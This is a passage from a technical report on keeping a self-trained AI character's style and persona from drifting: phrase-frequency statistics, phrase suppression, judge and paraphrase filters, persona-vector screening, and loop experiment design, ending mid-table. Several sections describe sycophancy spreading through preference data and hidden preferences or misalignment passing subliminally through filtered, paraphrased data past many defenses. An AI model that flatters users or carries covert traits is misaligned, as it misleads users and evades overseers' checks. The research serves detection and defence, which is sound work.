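### Comparing phrase rates with human writing

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) describe a procedure for finding a model's overused phrases. They had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts, removed common words such as "the", and counted the remaining words, word pairs and triples. They then divided the frequency of each by its frequency in human writing, mostly Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books. The name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common in Gemma 3 12B's stories as in human text. To keep the name of a single story's main character off the list, they required a phrase to appear in responses to at least three prompts.

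The human text used for comparison must be of the same genre as the generated text. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted emphatic corrections such as "This is not a course. It is a journey" in English writing. People used them 17.2 times per 10,000 words in argumentative essays but 1.2 times in encyclopedia articles. Claude models used them about twice as often as people did in speeches, but about a fifth as often in informal answers to questions. Neither difference would be statistically significant after correcting for the number of genres tested, but human rates vary enough between genres that a mismatched reference would be misleading.

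Dividing one rate by the other also gives too much weight to rare phrases, because a phrase that never occurs in the human text has an infinite ratio. A smoothed log-odds score avoids this. If g of G generated texts and h of H human texts contain a phrase, the score is

log[(g + 0.5) / (G − g + 0.5)] − log[(h + 0.5) / (H − h + 0.5)]

Adding 0.5 to every count keeps the score finite. Its standard error, which shows how much of it could be chance, is approximately

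√[1/(g + 0.5) + 1/(G − g + 0.5) + 1/(h + 0.5) + 1/(H − h + 0.5)]

In the made-up example below, a developer has 10,000 generated answers and 10,000 human answers to similar prompts. Variants such as "goblin", "goblins" and "gremlin" count as one group, because each could look harmless if counted separately.

| Phrase group | Generated texts | Human texts | Log-odds score | Score ÷ standard error |
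| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goblins and gremlins | 240 | 4 | 4.0 | 8.4 |
| "Velvet lantern" | 4 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| "Let's dig in" | 700 | 90 | 2.1 | 18.7 |
| "Not just X, but Y" | 1,800 | 600 | 1.2 | 24.9 |
| Frogs | 58 | 26 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

"Velvet lantern" would rank first by plain ratio, but four texts are too few to matter. The developer can ignore any group whose last figure is below 3 and rank the rest by log-odds score. When a script tests thousands of phrases, some will pass that cutoff by chance, so a person should read examples of each phrase that passes before changing anything.

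Reading the texts also separates tics from ordinary uses. OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs in its data were legitimate. In the example, suppose 51 of the 58 frog texts are about real frogs because one scene involves a garden pond. The developer should leave those 51 alone. Suppose also that 12 of the 240 goblin texts are about fantasy games, and the other 228 mention goblins only as decoration.

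The developer can drop those 228 texts, which make up only 2.3% of the data, and generate replacements from the same scenes. Without replacements, the filter could remove many of the most playful conversations and weaken the playful trait. The template "not just X, but Y" needs a cap instead, since people use it too. To match the human rate, the developer can keep 600 of the 1,800 texts unchanged, chosen at random within each type of scene. Rewriting the sentence that contains the template in each of the other 1,200 is better than dropping them, which would remove 12% of the dataset. "Let's dig in" may be a phrase the developer wants.

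For DPO data, the developer should also compare how often each phrase appears in the chosen and rejected answers. If the rejected answers rarely contain a phrase, training can make the model use it more often, even if the phrase is no more common in the chosen answers than in human writing.

### Errors in the counts

Search patterns make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others. Boggia tested a pattern for the Italian equivalent of "not X, but Y" against human labels. Real emphatic corrections made up 82% of the passages it flagged in model-written text but only 17% of those it flagged in human text, where most were ordinary contrasts. Comparing raw counts could therefore understate the model's overuse by a factor of nearly five. The two people who labeled the passages often disagreed, so these percentages are rough.

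Frequency alone also doesn't show whether a phrase is a problem. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of a similar tic in Mandarin, separates how often a construction occurs from whether it suits its context. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites an industry study by Druck and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra used "corrective framing" about 12 times as often as people did. That category includes "rather than" and "does not", which are often the clearest way to state a real contrast.

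Even an imperfect filter can stop a known tic from growing. In the one-tic example, a filter that removes a fraction d of the texts with the tic lowers the tic's growth factor from about 1.2 per round to 1.2 × (1 − d), so the tic declines if the filter catches more than one-sixth of those texts. Boggia's pattern found 52% of real cases, which would cut the tic's rate by about 42% per round in this example.

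Filtering may still not be enough, because a phrase can appear far more often in a model's output than in its training data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models and found at least one of 11 words, such as "Elias" and "lighthouse", in 88.3% of them. One of the models, OLMo 3, has public training data, and fewer than 4% of the stories in its post-training data contained any of the words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data, all far below the rate in the generated stories. The developer should therefore count phrases again in the trained model's answers, even if the training data looks clean.

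### How much suppression costs in quality

A developer can also stop a phrase from entering the data. Paech and colleagues' Antislop sampler checks the text as a model writes it. When a listed phrase appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely, and continues from there. At moderate strength, it allows a phrase when no good alternative exists, so an essay on tapestries can still include the word "tapestry".

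At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase, and the writing scored slightly better than before. But it reduced generation speed by 69% with 1,000 listed phrases and by 96% with 8,000. That may be too slow for a public chatbot, but a developer who generates one batch of training data per round, with a few dozen listed phrases, can probably accept the slowdown.

Paech and colleagues also trained models to avoid the listed phrases, using a method they call final token preference optimization (FTPO). It works like DPO on a single token, the one that would begin the listed phrase. It makes several alternatives more likely, stops once they are ahead by a set margin, and penalizes changes to all other tokens. The table compares FTPO with DPO on the same data for Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5 scored the writing, and variety of wording is relative to the original model.

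| Method | Phrases on the list | Reduction in their use | Writing quality | Variety of wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

Suppressing the listed phrases with FTPO did little harm, but DPO did a lot, especially when the list was long. Forbidding the first token of every listed phrase was even worse, with a quality score of 28 for the longest list. FTPO cut the listed phrases by 89% in Mistral Small but by only 66% in Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers had to train more cautiously because it tended to break down. All these tests used creative writing, and none measured an assistant's character.

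Boggia's small pilot is closer to thinning, because it used ordinary supervised training. An adapter (a small set of added weights) trained on 797 plainly worded Italian answers cut Qwen2.5-7B's emphatic corrections from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words. An earlier DPO run on 570 pairs had raised them from 60.3 to 68.9. The supervised training cut them too far, since Italian writers use about 12 per 10,000 words in argument and 14 in speeches. Running the adapter at three-quarters strength brought the rate in arguments back to 12.3 but left the rate in speeches at zero. The pilot tested only six prompts and did not measure whether the answers kept their meaning.

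### Substitute tics

When a developer bans a word that a model overuses, the model may use the same replacement every time. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde measured this in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), using the names of characters in 44,782 stories by 20 models. Their main measure is the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name.

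That probability averaged 7.3% without any controls. The researchers then told each model not to use its 20 most common names. Those names' contribution fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, while the contribution from other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Gemma, for instance, named 44 characters Hemlock. Total repetition still fell by more than three-quarters, so the researchers' conclusion that a ban moves the repetition elsewhere applies to only a small part of it.

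The ban had other drawbacks. In English stories, the share of characters with names from official registers fell from 52% to 20%, as models used more invented names. The ban also backfired with Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely named its characters until it was given the list and then called 78 of them Zorvath. A vague instruction to avoid clichéd names did not reduce repetition.

A running count of names worked better than a fixed list. The model writes a story with blanks for the names and proposes five sets of names to fill them. A program rejects any set containing a name given to 2% or more of the characters in the model's earlier stories or in the current run. This cut the probability of a shared name to 0.4%, and 44% of English characters still had registered names. The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as writing the story directly. Most of the gain came from asking for several sets,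 since the same procedure without the count reduced repetition by 89%. But without the count, one Qwen model kept using "Elara" for 9% to 12% of its characters throughout a run of 209 stories.

Names are unusually easy to replace, so these results may not carry over to phrases that shape a whole sentence. A developer can still apply the idea of a running count to these phrases by calculating, in each round, the log-odds score of every phrase in the new batch against the first batch and against human text. Phrases that are becoming more common will then stand out even if nobody has listed them.

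Otherwise, a substitute can spread for many rounds before anyone notices. Suppose the judge in the one-tic example favors texts that mention any whimsical creature, and the developer filters out every goblin but overlooks gnomes, which appear in 0.2% of texts. If each round's data replaces the previous round's, gnomes will appear in 1.2% of texts after ten rounds and 7% after twenty, even if the model never swaps a goblin for a gnome.

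### Signature phrases and the habit behind the words

Comparing a character's writing with human writing will flag many of its distinctive phrases, some of which may be intentional. If the constitution describes an assistant that opens difficult problems with "Let's dig in", cutting the phrase to the human rate would remove part of the character. The developer can exempt such phrases from the filter, as Paech and colleagues' software allows. An exempt phrase still needs an upper limit, perhaps its rate in an early batch that people read and approved, because a phrase that is charming in 7% of answers can become irritating in 40%.

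Before thinning, the developer can delete the listed phrases from a set of test answers and run a persona classifier, like the one Maiya and colleagues used, to check how much the character depends on them. If the classifier still identifies the persona, the developer can probably remove the phrases. If it doesn't, the training may have taught a few catchphrases instead of a trait, in which case removing them would leave little of the character.

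Filtering with word lists also doesn't remove the disposition that produces the words. Filtering the "You're not just X, you're Y" template out of the text from Roe and colleagues' sycophantic models would leave the praise for dangerous plans in the data and remove an easy way to spot it. Likewise, a model that no longer mentions goblins can keep adding unrequested whimsical comparisons.

The developer should therefore have a judge model count the broader habit, such as unnecessary playful metaphors, as well as the listed words. If the words become rarer but the habit doesn't, the developer should find out what favors it, as OpenAI did by comparing rewards for answers with and without goblins.

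## Rewriting or filtering generated text for style

A judge model that can count instances of a broad habit, such as unnecessary playful metaphors, can also filter the training texts, and a second model can rewrite the texts that fail. Both kinds of style normalization can catch habits that a word list would miss, such as a gushing tone. But they also let another model influence the character, and neither reliably removes traits that aren't visible in the text.

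### Setting a reference for normal style

The simplest filter uses a trait score. The developer describes the unwanted habit and has a judge model score both a reference set of answers and the new batch from 0 to 100. The developer then rejects any new answer that scores higher than, say, 95% of the reference answers and generates replacements from the same scenes. Human answers to similar prompts can serve as the reference, but most in-character text will look extreme beside them. If the character is supposed to have some of the trait, an early batch that people have read and approved is a better reference.

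LLM judges are most reliable on easy cases. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people compared pairs of texts that GPT-4.1-mini had scored for an "evil" trait. One person agreed with the model on 28 of 30 pairs and the other on 29, but each pair combined a text scored below 20 with one scored above 70. A filter's hard decisions are about texts near the threshold, so the developer should label a few dozen of those by hand.

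In the second design, another model paraphrases each answer in a plainer register, and a judge discards any paraphrase that changes the meaning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had GPT-4o-mini score each paraphrase's faithfulness from 0 to 1 and kept only those above 0.95. A second judge then rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases of neutral sentences. The instructions and examples set the target style. Where they leave a choice open, the text will follow the paraphraser's own habits.

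To match length and formatting, the developer needs separate reference answers for each type of prompt, because a good answer about grief differs in both from a good answer about spreadsheets. The developer records how long the reference answers are and how often they use lists or headers, then selects generated answers to match. This can waste a lot of text. Suppose half of the reference answers to personal questions are under 150 words, but only 100 of 1,000 generated answers are. Matching the reference would mean keeping those 100 and only 100 of the longer ones, and discarding the other 800. Requesting the right lengths during generation wastes less text.

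### Filtering on internal trait directions

A filter can also score a model's internal activity instead of the words in a text. As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to find traits in these activations. Lambert explains that the method starts with a plain description of a trait and compares answers that show the trait with answers that don't. Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's gives a direction, v, that represents the trait.

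To screen training data, the developer calculates

score = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

where a( ) stands for the activations when the model reads the prompt followed by that answer. The reference is the answer the model would have given anyway, so a high score marks a text that would push the model toward the trait.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this filter on datasets in which half of the examples had flaws, such as bad medical advice. They measured two traits, evil and sycophancy. Removing the highest-scoring examples generally lowered the trait in the trained model. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, or 57 seconds without the reference term. A method that estimates how each example would change the model's weights took 1,170 seconds but worked better when the data looked nothing like the trait. On math solutions with mistakes,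 the fastest filter sometimes missed the harmful examples entirely.

If the current model in a character loop writes both the training and reference answers under the same instructions, this formula gives an average score of zero, however flattering the model has become. The developer should therefore take the reference answers from the model as it was before the loop began.

### How a filter adds traits

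Every filter can make a feature more common if texts with that feature are more likely to pass. Suppose a judge meant to screen out flattery also favors tidy formatting, so it accepts 80% of answers with bulleted lists and 60% of answers without them. If each round's data replaces the last and a restarted model reproduces it exactly, the odds of a list grow by a third per round. Lists that start in 20% of answers reach 51% after five rounds and 82% after ten. The filter may well reduce flattery as intended while causing this unintended increase in lists.

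The developer can find such side effects by using the same log-odds score as for repeated phrases to compare the accepted texts with the rejected ones. A feature that is much more common in the accepted texts will probably spread.

Real preference data shows a similar effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. The rate rose from about 12% to 32% during DPO. For nearly half of the DPO pairs, GPT-4.1 had judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on those pairs alone produced less than half of the increase.

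Blank and colleagues suggest that larger models write better answers and are also more sycophantic, so a judge that picks good answers tends to pick those written by more sycophantic models. In the similar Tülu 3 pipeline, however, which also used GPT-judged pairs, sycophancy fell slightly during DPO.

### Where a filtered loop ends up

Guo and colleagues ran ten restarted rounds, and the type of filter determined what survived. They kept all of the generated passages, a random 70%, or the 70% that scored highest on three tasks. A larger model scored each passage by checking whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

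The score for how systematically sentence structure follows meaning started at 0.41. It ended at 0.31 without a filter, 0.33 with the random filter and 0.48 with the task-scored filter. The score measures language structure rather than persona, so it does not directly show whether a filter would preserve warmth or limit flattery.

The task-scored filter raised the score above that of human-written text, which was only 0.43, so it did more than preserve existing qualities. Some drift remained, as irregular verb forms became 15% less common with the filter, compared with 43% without one. Guo and colleagues recommend using a judge from a different model family, because a related judge may give higher scores to text simply because it resembles its own.

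Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, offer a theory of why outside checks help at first and where they lead. They use linear regression, in which a model estimates a set of weights θ from examples with inputs x and a noisy label y. An outside verifier has its own estimate of the weights, θ_c, and accepts an example only if

|y − x · θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

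Here ‖x‖ is the size of the inputs, σ_c allows for noise, and a smaller r makes the verifier stricter. The filter removes examples with large random errors, but it also pulls the model toward θ_c. If the verifier is accurate and there is plenty of synthetic data, one round can give a better estimate than the original real data did.

Yi and colleagues prove that over many rounds, as batches grow, the model converges to the verifier's θ_c, even if θ_c is incorrect. The verifier's strictness affects how fast the model converges, but not the end point. In iterated-learning theory, by contrast, an unfiltered chain drifts toward the learner's own prior.

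For a character, the verifier's view would be the kind of answer the judge scores highest. Suppose the constitution calls for a warmth score of 80, but the judge gives its highest scores to answers at 60. If each round closes a fifth of the gap, the character's warmth falls to about 62 after ten rounds. Loosening the filter would only delay this drift. The theory assumes that each round trains only on new synthetic data, so adding an anchor or keeping data from earlier rounds could change the outcome.

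The experiments fit the theory, but their tasks are far from character training. An image generator that had seen only 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds when a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits filtered its output. With weaker verifiers, it stopped improving early or got worse. A small language model that wrote news summaries improved for several rounds and then leveled off. In the image test, Yi and colleagues kept the best 10% of images for each digit, because otherwise most of the selected images would have been of the easy digits. A style filter should likewise compare conversations within each type of scene, or it may reject most of the difficult ones.

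### Traits that pass through clean text

Filters and paraphrasers work on visible text, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from text that shows no visible sign of it. Gisler and colleagues recount that Cloud's team told a model it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, discarded any output that referred to the trait, and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned models passed on their misalignment in the same way. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found that it largely required the teacher (the model that writes the data) and the student to share a base model.

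The proposed explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's output moves it toward the other, whatever the output is about. Character training on self-generated data meets the shared-weights condition by definition, because the model or its direct predecessor writes the data.

### Tests of paraphrasing

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a trait can pass through a faithful paraphrase. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. They then trained the original model on 10,000 of the paraphrases that passed their filters. This training raised the model's preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11, compared with training on paraphrases from a neutral version of the model. The effects for elephants and wolves were two or three points, and the effect for owls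 was not statistically significant.

The dolphin effect was nearly as large (18 points) when the sentences described dolphins as vicious or ugly. Because the paraphraser in these tests had the trait itself, the tests show that a model can't be relied on to remove its trait from its own text, but not that a paraphraser without the trait would fail.

In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a model with a hidden preference answered ordinary requests, and filters removed every answer that mentioned the subject of that preference. The student model still picked up the preference after a different model had paraphrased every sample. The preference also survived ten other defenses applied to the data.

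Part of the explanation may be that the text contained hints of the trait. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, examined the data meant to pass on a liking for Catholicism and found that about one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A faithful paraphrase could easily keep such hints, since they are part of the meaning.

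Rewording only the prompts is a weaker measure, and the results conflict. Schrodi and colleagues found in an earlier study that it reduced trait transfer, but Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* that traits still passed to the student model in many tests.

### Tests with a different model

Changing the model weakens the transfer much more consistently. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia and OLMo models and varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted the students that ended up preferring the target animal more strongly than every student in a control group. For those students, the last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal.

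| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Sharing a base model therefore makes a large difference, though it isn't necessary. Feng and colleagues found the same with larger models. After training on a million number sequences generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats, Qwen students named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama student named it in a few percent.

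Other teams found no transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals using number sequences from OLMo and Qwen, and neither model picked up the other's preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on a teacher's ordinary answers raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 44% when both had the same base model, but the skill did not pass to a student with a different one.

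The result for sycophancy, the closest to a persona trait, is less reassuring. In the other large part of OLMo 3's DPO data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much less sycophantic Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Blank and colleagues found no overt examples of sycophantic agreement in the data, yet training on these pairs alone raised the sycophancy rate to 35%. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%. The student was an OLMo model, so sycophancy passed between model families. Supervised training on the chosen answers had less than half the effect of DPO, which suggests that much of the effect came from the contrast between the two writers.

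A paraphraser from another model family is therefore a better choice than the model itself. It should weaken any effect that depends on shared weights, but traces of the persona may remain in the text's meaning, and the paraphraser's own habits can enter the data.

Changing the training process can limit drift more than cleaning the text does. Yanagisawa and colleagues added a penalty, strongest early in training, for moving away from the original model's predictions. With the penalty, training on math reasoning data raised the target animal's probability by an average of 0.9 points instead of 3.3, and raised math accuracy by 22 points instead of 23.

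Another restraint, penalizing the size of weight changes, strengthened subliminal learning in Feng and colleagues' tests. Training a very small adapter instead of the whole model also strengthened it, raising the share of answers naming the cat from 3% to 87%. Developers who train adapters, as many do to save money, therefore have more reason to test for subliminal learning.

### What style normalization costs the character

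A paraphrase can keep the meaning of an answer but lose its voice. A joke often depends on its exact wording, and a judge that checks only for changes in meaning will approve a version that is no longer funny. The instruction to write plainly makes this more likely because it discourages devices such as rhetorical questions, which were already among the first constructions to disappear in Guo and colleagues' unfiltered loops. On average, such constructions lasted about four rounds, while basic sentence patterns lasted almost nine.

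None of the studies discussed here measured how much warmth or humor a paraphraser removes. The closest measured trade-off comes from a test by Yanagisawa and colleagues, which changed the training instead of the text. They trained a small Qwen model on math solutions that GPT-4.1 nano had written in French. Averaged over training, the Qwen model answered 75% of English questions in French, up from 5.5% before training. The early penalty kept the rate at 5.5%, but math accuracy rose from 29% to only 52%, compared with 59% without the penalty. Applying the penalty only in the first pass over the data gave 56% accuracy and 7% French answers.

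The penalty in that experiment suppressed unwanted French, but it would have suppressed the French just as well if the developer had wanted it. A general instruction to normalize style has the same problem. Developers can avoid this by telling the paraphraser what to keep, much as Kutasov and colleagues had Claude refer to the constitution when rewriting its answers. When rewriting text for a character, the paraphraser should see the constitution and several approved answers, and should change only the sentences that a judge has flagged.

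The developer can check whether rewriting has damaged the persona by running a persona classifier on the texts before and after. People should also compare some pairs without knowing which version is which, since a classifier might still detect a humorous persona in a text whose jokes no longer work.

### Filtering a few texts or rewriting all of them

The measured results do not favor rewriting everything. They come from different traits and setups, so the table is only a rough comparison.

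| Step | Text removed or changed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second judge filters answers for hints of Catholicism | About 2% removed | Preference roughly halved (Feng and colleagues) |
| A trait-direction filter keeps the safest human-written chat data | 95% removed | "Evil" score of 0.8 instead of 2.3, with the same score for multi-turn conversation (Kowal and colleagues) |
| A similar filter looks for examples that teach sycophancy | Up to 60,000 preference pairs removed | Little change (Blank and colleagues) |
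| Another model paraphrases every answer | All changed | Hidden preference still transferred (Draganov and colleagues) |

The result in the first row is encouraging but tentative, because it comes from one training run per setting and the 2% is an estimate from a sample of the original data. Filtering worked there because a stricter judge could find the remaining hints, but it failed on sycophancy because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

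For a trait spread that thinly, a developer may have to change the training rather than the data. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) left the same kind of preference data unchanged and penalized the model for relying on its internal sycophancy direction when it preferred one answer to another. This reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and preserved their general abilities. Training can shift the direction, so the developer needs to refit the detector afterwards.

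A calculation made for this report shows how much the choice could matter for an intended trait. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are warm, but only 20% would be if written in the paraphraser's own manner. Each rewrite is equally likely to keep the original manner or replace it with the paraphraser's. If the developer rewrites every answer and each round's data replaces the previous round's, the share of warm answers falls to 55% after one round and about 20% after ten.

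Now suppose the developer rewrites only flagged texts. The judge flags 80% of the texts that contain a tic and, by mistake, 3% of the others. As in the earlier example, the tic starts at 2% and wins 60% of comparisons. Each rewrite removes it half the time. Under both policies the tic falls below 0.1% within ten rounds, but warmth stays at about 78% if the developer rewrites only flagged texts. Most of the remaining loss comes from the judge's mistakes, so a more precise judge would preserve more of the character.

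Even a light filter can weaken a trait if it removes only the texts that score highest on it. Suppose warmth scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and the developer rejects everything above 85 as gushing. That removes 7% of the texts and lowers the average to 68.6. If the next model reproduces the filtered texts exactly, the average stays at 68.6 because nothing scores above 85. If each new model instead produces the original spread around the new average, the filter removes high-scoring texts again each round, and the average falls to about 63 after ten rounds.

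To avoid this, the developer can sample the accepted texts so that their scores have the same distribution as those in the approved batch. Some very warm answers would then remain in the data, about as many as people had approved at the start.

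## Running the controls together and testing what each one adds

When a developer applies all five controls in sequence, each one changes the text that the next one works on. For example, a style filter that discards a quarter of the model's answers also raises the share of human-written text in what is left. No published experiment compares different orders, so the order below is based on practical reasoning.

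### One round from start to finish

1. Freeze the anchor and the test prompts. A developer who picks them after seeing the new batch can too easily favor the result they hope for. People should write the test prompts, and none of these should appear in the anchor or the coverage grid.
2. Generate conversations across the coverage grid. Later steps can remove or reword texts, but they can't supply a situation that the model never wrote about.
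3. Remove near-duplicates and thin overused phrases. Counting phrases is cheap, and at this stage the counts still describe the model's own habits.
4. Apply any style filter or rewriting, then count phrases again, since a rewriting model has favorite phrases too. Refill the parts of the grid that lost the most conversations.
5. Add the batch to the pool if the loop accumulates data, and recompute the anchor share.
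6. Train from the chosen starting weights, normally the original ones.
7. Evaluate the new model with a judge that took no part in the filtering.
8. Continue, go back a round or stop, following rules that the developer wrote before the loop began.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong. Suppose a developer plans a 20% anchor, with 2,000 human answers and 8,000 self-written ones. If the filters then remove 2,000 of the self-written answers, the anchor rises to 25% of the texts. But if the human answers average 150 words and the model's average 400, the anchor is only 11% of the words, and supervised training usually gives every word equal weight. The threshold for stopping growth in the one-tic example was about 17%, so a developer who counts texts could conclude that the anchor is large enough even though its share of the words is below that threshold.

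Reading the data carefully cannot replace step 7. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built thousands of small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in unrelated areas. When machine learning researchers examined a sample of 64 datasets, they correctly identified a behavior the data would cause in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading AI model was right in 86%, so having one review each batch is worthwhile. Ye and colleagues also used different judges for the search and the final scoring, because a long search can find datasets that score well only because of a judge's weaknesses. A character loop that filters with one judge for ten rounds has the same risk.

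### Comparing twelve loops

Testing five controls properly takes twelve loops: a baseline with no controls, five loops with one control each, one with all five, and five that each leave one out. Testing every combination would take 32. Running a control alone shows whether it can limit a habit without the others, and leaving it out of the full set shows what it adds to them.

These two tests can give very different answers. The table below was calculated for this report from the one-tic example and is not a published result. The tic starts at 2% and wins 60% of comparisons, and each loop runs for ten rounds. The anchor makes up 20% of each new batch. Thinning removes 30% of the new self-written texts that contain a listed phrase, but doesn't touch the anchor or earlier batches. The last column follows a second tic that behaves the same way but isn't on the list.

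| Controls in use | Listed tic | Unlisted tic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11% | 11% |
| Anchor | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Accumulation | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Thinning | 0.4% | 11% |
| Anchor and accumulation | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Anchor and thinning | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Accumulation and thinning | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| All three | 1.6% | 2.6% |

The anchor alone cuts the listed tic from 11% to 4.5%, but removing it from the full set of controls lowers the tic slightly, from 1.6% to 1.4%. Thinning pushes the tic below the human rate, while the anchor keeps adding text that contains it at a rate of 2%. Accumulation also offsets some of the thinning because the old batches still contain the phrase. A developer who wants to eliminate the phrase should apply the list to the whole pool.

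Either the anchor or accumulation alone prevents most of the tics' growth over ten rounds, and adding the other does little more. Both matter far more for the tic that isn't on the phrase list, which thinning can't reduce. Every loop in the comparison should therefore leave at least one known tic off the list, or thinning will look like the only control worth having.

### Other conflicts between controls

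Varying the prompts can spread a tic along with the wanted trait. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, studied inoculation prompting, which tells a model to show an unwanted trait during training and then drops the instruction, so that the trait stays tied to the instruction. They trained models on a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and being playful. A single fixed instruction often suppressed both traits in ordinary use. Thousands of rewordings of the instruction restored the wanted trait, but in most setups they also made the unwanted one more common. By the same logic, a broad coverage grid could spread a tic beyond the diary entries where it began.

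A finer grid also leaves fewer human-written answers to anchor each cell. If 2,000 answers are spread evenly across 12 combinations of topic and tone, each combination gets about 167. Splitting those by six kinds of user leaves about 28 per cell, which may be too few to limit persona drift.

The anchor and the style filter can also duplicate each other if both use the same human answers as their reference. Both then pull the character toward a voice that isn't its own, which is another reason to use an approved early batch as the filter's reference instead.

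*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* offers a way to test whether controls interfere with each other. The study applied the same training method to two models with specially curated pretraining data and one without. In all three, strong inoculation cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and a formal test showed that the effects matched to within three percentage points. That margin would be too wide to be useful for a tic that appears in 2% of answers, so the developer has to choose a margin based on how often the habit appears.

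### Separating control from dilution

All the loops should train on the same number of tokens for the same number of steps. Otherwise, a control that discards text can seem to work only because the model trained less. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how to do this. Each model trained on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, and only the share of subtly harmful answers varied. Kaplan compared these models with one trained on correct answers alone, because any fine-tuning can change behavior. Training on correct answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

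Testing the anchor requires an extra comparison because, with a fixed total, adding 2,000 human answers means removing 2,000 self-written ones, which alone could weaken a tic. The developer can run another loop that replaces the anchor with text that has little style of its own, such as math solutions. If the tic weakens just as much, the human writing probably contributed nothing. Testing a filter requires a loop that discards the same number of texts at random and replaces them. To test accumulation, the developer can train on a fixed-size sample from the pool, which keeps the total constant.

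Even then, a control may work by weakening everything the model learns in training. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, point out that a learning rate of zero would prevent any unwanted trait. They therefore trained models on a wanted and an unwanted trait at once and scored both. Across nine setups, methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often kept less of the wanted one. They also chose wanted traits that should spread to new topics, because a method that blocks all generalization could still score well if the wanted trait were only a narrow skill.

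The following results are invented to illustrate this in a character loop. Each figure is a percentage of test answers after ten rounds.

| Invented example | Tic | Flattery | Warmth | Playfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, no character training | 0.5 | 5 | 35 | 8 |
| Baseline loop | 11 | 20 | 82 | 63 |
| Loop with control A | 4 | 11 | 79 | 58 |
| Loop with control B | 4.5 | 11 | 52 | 28 |
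| Baseline loop with fewer training steps | 4.5 | 11 | 53 | 28 |

The first two columns give no reason to prefer A to B, but A keeps more than 90% of the warmth and playfulness that the baseline loop added to the original model, while B keeps only about 36%. B also leaves 38% of the added tic and 40% of the added flattery, so it has shrunk the increase in every trait by about the same factor. The last row shows that the developer could have done that by training less.

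General ability needs to be measured separately from persona drift. In Anthropic's *persona vectors* research, steering a model away from bad traits after training reversed the personality changes but made the model less intelligent.

### How many answers and how many runs

Suppose a tic appears in 2% of answers from one loop and 3% from another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs this many independent answers from each model:

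n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

Independent answers here means one answer per prompt, and few developers have 3,800 test prompts. Taking m answers to each prompt multiplies the total number of answers required by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.1, the requirements are as follows.

| Answers per prompt | Total answers | Prompts |
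| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
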